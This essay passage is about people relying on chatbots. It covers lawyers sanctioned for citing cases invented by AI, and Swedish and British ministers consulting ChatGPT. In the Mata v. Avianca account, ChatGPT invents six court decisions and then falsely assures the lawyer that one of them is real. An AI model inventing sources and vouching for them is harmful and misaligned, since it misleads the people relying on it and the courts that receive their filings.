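Lawyers who cite court cases invented by a chatbot are in almost the opposite position to the subpostmasters, because they are free to look up the cases and can find the error in a few minutes.

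The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline. The lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for his research in 2023, and the resulting brief cited six decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

Lawyers continued to submit citations invented by AI. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited in supporting documents did not exist. The client had used AI to help with the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer such cases for her to cite. A database of such cases from around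 the world, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, passed 500 entries in late 2025.

Sanctions may have had some effect despite these numbers. Many more people were using chatbots by then, and nobody knows how many filings contained AI research that was accurate or that a lawyer had corrected. Charlotin's list also includes people who represented themselves and may never have heard of Schwartz. But by 2025 the Alabama lawyers, who belonged to a large firm, almost certainly knew of the risk.

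Some lawyers may have learned from experience not to check the citations chatbots give them. Suppose, for illustration, that each citation has a 1% chance of being invented and that a brief contains ten of them. About 90% of briefs will have no invented citations, so a lawyer who never checks will usually save time and suffer no harm. He may know that chatbots make up cases and still feel, after several successful briefs, that his own way of using them is safe.

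### Ministers who consult a chatbot

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat fairly often for a second opinion. He said he asked, for example, what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics said that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and his office replied that he did not give it sensitive information.

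In Britain, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and reported on them in March 2025. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what scientific terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

Neither case shows that a chatbot decided government policy, or that either man trusted it more than he should have. The definition of antimatter that Kyle asked for is easy to check in a textbook. Kristersson's question about taking the opposite course is more like a Zande householder's question about where to build, because a government that follows the advice will not see what would have happened otherwise. The release of Kyle's records let other people read the answers he received, whereas the verdicts of a Zande prince's oracle were secret.
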